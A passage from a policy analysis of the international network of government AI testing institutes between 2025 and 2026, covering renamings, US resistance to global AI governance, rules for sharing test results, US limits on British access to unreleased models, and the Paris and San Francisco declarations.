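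The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Its joint exercises had been about test methods from the start, so the new name describes them fairly well. The change may also have made it easier for the American government to stay. Yet the Network's founding priorities had included research on AI risks, and the UK government's announcement mentions innovation, jobs and public trust but not risk.

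| Body | New name | What changed in practice | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | No work on bias or free speech; a new team on criminal misuse | Tests of frontier models; joint exercises |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | A duty to resist foreign regulation; tests of rivals' models | Tests for weapons and cyber risks; membership of the Network |
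| The Network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Britain became coordinator | The same ten members; joint work on test methods |

The institute's partners had no vote on the American change.

### The American case against global governance

The UN General Assembly approved the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. On 24 September, the day before the Dialogue was launched, the White House's Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country to push back.

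CSIS gives several reasons for the American position. The administration believes that international bodies slow innovation, promote values it does not share and give China more influence. It would rather set standards by exporting American technology, so that other countries adopt American methods along with American chips and models. It also doubts that AI poses risks extreme enough to justify global rules. Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation".

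American withdrawal is an odd response to the reasonable worry about China. China has backed the UN as the main place for AI rules, and CSIS argues that withdrawal leaves a vacuum for China to fill. The argument from exports is stronger, since a country with most of the leading developers can shape foreign practice without a treaty. This approach works less well on governments that fear losing access to those exports.

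A change of party does not fully explain the American reversal. President Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, so foreign governments could not have predicted the American position of 2025 even from his own record.

The administration still cooperates abroad, mostly in groups it leads. One is Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group has 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and that critics complain it is non-binding, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration under the initiative that favours growth over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). Washington objects much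 less to common measurements than to common rules, especially when the measurements start from an American draft, as the Network's first guidance did.

### What the institutes can afford to share

An institute's most useful findings are often the hardest to share, because a method for getting dangerous help from a model is useful to attackers as well as testers. Results on an unreleased model arrive in time to change the release, but if they leaked, competitors could learn what a company is about to sell.

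*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how the British and American institutes could decide what to share with the Network. An institute asks whether an item contains a company's confidential information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or cause harm. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item. If the answer is unclear, it decides case by case. If either answer is a clear yes, it withholds the item from the Network for now but may still share it with a trusted ally.

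| Who receives it | Information | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All members, by default | Lessons on running an institute, testing software, definitions of an incident, standards for evaluation and risk management | Low |
| Members, case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results on models already released | Attackers learn which dangers to pursue; companies object to the detail |
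| Trusted allies at most | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyberattacks on developers, trade secrets | Theft of models; companies stop cooperating |

The number of recipients matters because any of them might leak. Suppose each institute that holds a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n institutes leaks it is

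1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 2.0 percent for two institutes and 9.6 percent for ten. Each extra recipient adds about one percentage point, so telling it is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds about a hundredth of the damage a leak would do. A format for incident reports easily passes that test. A working method for getting help with a pathogen probably fails it for most recipients.

Sharing harmless information also has drawbacks. Thurnherr warns that institutes may all come to rely on the same methods and miss the same mistakes, and that a research plan becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. The proposal is one researcher's judgment about broad categories, and Thurnherr accepts that each needs subdividing. It fits the Network's record fairly well, since most of what members have published together belongs in the first row or the safer part of the second.

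The British and American institutes had gone further in late 2024, when they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Thurnherr assumes that both would keep such access, but says the proposed framework could become outdated if they lost their information advantage. The British institute had trouble keeping its access in 2026.

### American limits on foreign access

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, and the company disabled both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. As written, the order would also have barred British government testers from using the models.

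Allies reacted quickly. Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Fortune reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the interval making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

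The next limits affected British testing more directly. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them.

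*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that by 11 October the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. If the report is right, Washington's permission mattered even for access to models from Google DeepMind, which is based in the same city as the institute.

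The evidence for these episodes is uneven. Anthropic and the commerce secretary both spoke publicly about the June controls, and Anthropic also said publicly that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. The account of the White House's request in September relies on unnamed officials and sources, and the reports disagree about how strict it was. Kelly describes a request to wait, while Butcher describes an order to stop sharing. One official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first. Yet Jones reports that the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in September, in the week of its release. Both accounts can be true if American officials had already finished reviewing Astra.

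Even a short wait can matter. The models in the September request went on sale on 22 September, so if the companies complied, British testers lost the chance to find problems before the models' release. The testers regained access through lobbying, and the two governments' 2024 memorandum gave Britain nothing to enforce.

### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods.

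Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It is unclear which other governments heard early.

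This is close to the order Thurnherr's proposal would produce. The methods were confidential and dangerous, so the companies' own government heard first and then told a close ally. The Network would have been a poor channel for the details, because it has ten members and no publicly described secure system of its own. Its members still had a stake, since Kenyan and South Korean banks may use the same algorithms as American ones.

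The case was unusually easy in one respect, because the companies could publish the warning and keep the method secret. A bank can move to newer encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. If a model had instead found an easier way to make a pathogen, there might be no replacement to recommend, and an attacker could learn from the warning alone that the search was worthwhile. Governments would have to decide which partners to trust with the details, and a country that had never built that trust would probably be the last to get them.

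### New commitments in autumn 2026

Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership on 13 October 2026. They first announced it in May 2024, so it has outlasted two changes of prime minister in Britain and one in Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out work on common security standards, regular exchanges about frontier capabilities and risks, and better information sharing. Sensitive reports will go through Five Eyes channels, used by the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments evidently trust those channels more than the Network for such material.

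The partnership has lasted but has not become much firmer. The two governments are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, as other governments were at Bletchley in 2023. The planned standards should help each country recognise good security practices, but neither country promises to accept the other's test results.

A wider group signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open to new supporters, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra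 Leone.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised ways to shut down models under their control, including during training, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also recognised the Network's role in making results comparable, so governments that wanted more cooperation chose to use the existing body instead of replacing it.

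The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Unlike the earlier Canadian version, the Dutch version lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but neither creates a body to carry it out. The signatories will only explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

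The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore made promises that their own government did not. They can keep some of these alone, such as building shutdown mechanisms. But they also promised to support independent evaluation, and the reports from September suggest that the US government can delay that when the evaluator is foreign.

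News came a week later that the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other participants in Pax Silica. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

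The declaration deals much more with who may obtain AI technology than with whether the technology is safe. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as an agreement to secure the supply chain against China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group "an exclusive small circle".

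The two declarations divided the Network's members.

| Members of the Network | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Japan | Signed | Signed |
| Canada, France | Signed | Did not sign |
| Australia, Singapore, South Korea, United States | Did not sign | Signed |
| European Commission, Kenya | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The table shows where governments are putting new effort. Six of the ten members joined the American agreement on protecting technology, and only four joined the French one on making it safe. This is not a split into hostile camps. The texts cover different subjects, Britain and Japan signed both, and Canada could hardly join a declaration by members of a group it doesn't belong to.

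### Hollowed out or bent

These events support two different readings of the Network's informal design. The first is that the lack of a treaty made cooperation easy to weaken. The American government rewrote its institute's mandate without asking anyone and later delayed British tests, yet it kept its place in the Network and its influence over the guidance. By contrast, ending wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada in 1946 required an act of Congress.

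On the other reading, the loose design let cooperation weaken without ending. An administration that rejects global governance might have left a body with binding duties, but it could remain in the Network because membership placed no burden on it and required no change of policy. British access returned within weeks, and the joint guidance appeared in July 2026 despite all the events since the first exercise.

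Formal membership would not necessarily have kept the United States involved. In January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, a treaty body it had belonged to since 1948. The treaty arrangements did not prevent the exit, but they delayed it by a year, which is useful when partners need time to replace money and staff.

The evidence so far suggests that the answer differs by kind of work. Cooperation on test methods changed under pressure but continued. Access to unreleased models was never secure, because it depended from the beginning on companies' goodwill and American consent, and no founding text gave foreign institutes a right to it.

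The unchanged list of members is weak evidence for either reading, because it is likely under both. Suppose someone thinks the two readings equally likely, and that the list had a 90 percent chance of staying the same if the Network were hollow and a 95 percent chance if it had merely bent. Seeing the same list should raise their confidence in bending from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If regular British access before release had a 20 percent chance on the first reading and a 70 percent chance on the second, seeing it would raise their confidence from 50 percent to 78 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the useful evidence is conduct that requires a government to give something up.

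| Future event | If the Network is hollow | If it has bent |
|---|---|---|
| American developers release new models | Britain must lobby again, or tests them only after release | Britain tests them before release, after a short American review |
| Members plan a joint exercise on a sensitive risk | The United States stays away, or the test uses only public material | The United States takes part and shares some of its own methods |
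| A joint test finds a serious fault in an American model | Members withhold the result from one another | Members share it, and the United States stays |

The EU AI Office is a further comparison because it has legal powers that the British institute lacks. If the US government again asked companies to keep a model from foreign testers, a company selling that model in Europe might have to refuse the request or risk a European fine. If the Office then got its documents while the British institute waited, that would be good evidence that founders should have given the institutes legal powers. If both waited, the design of the institutes would matter less than where the developers are.
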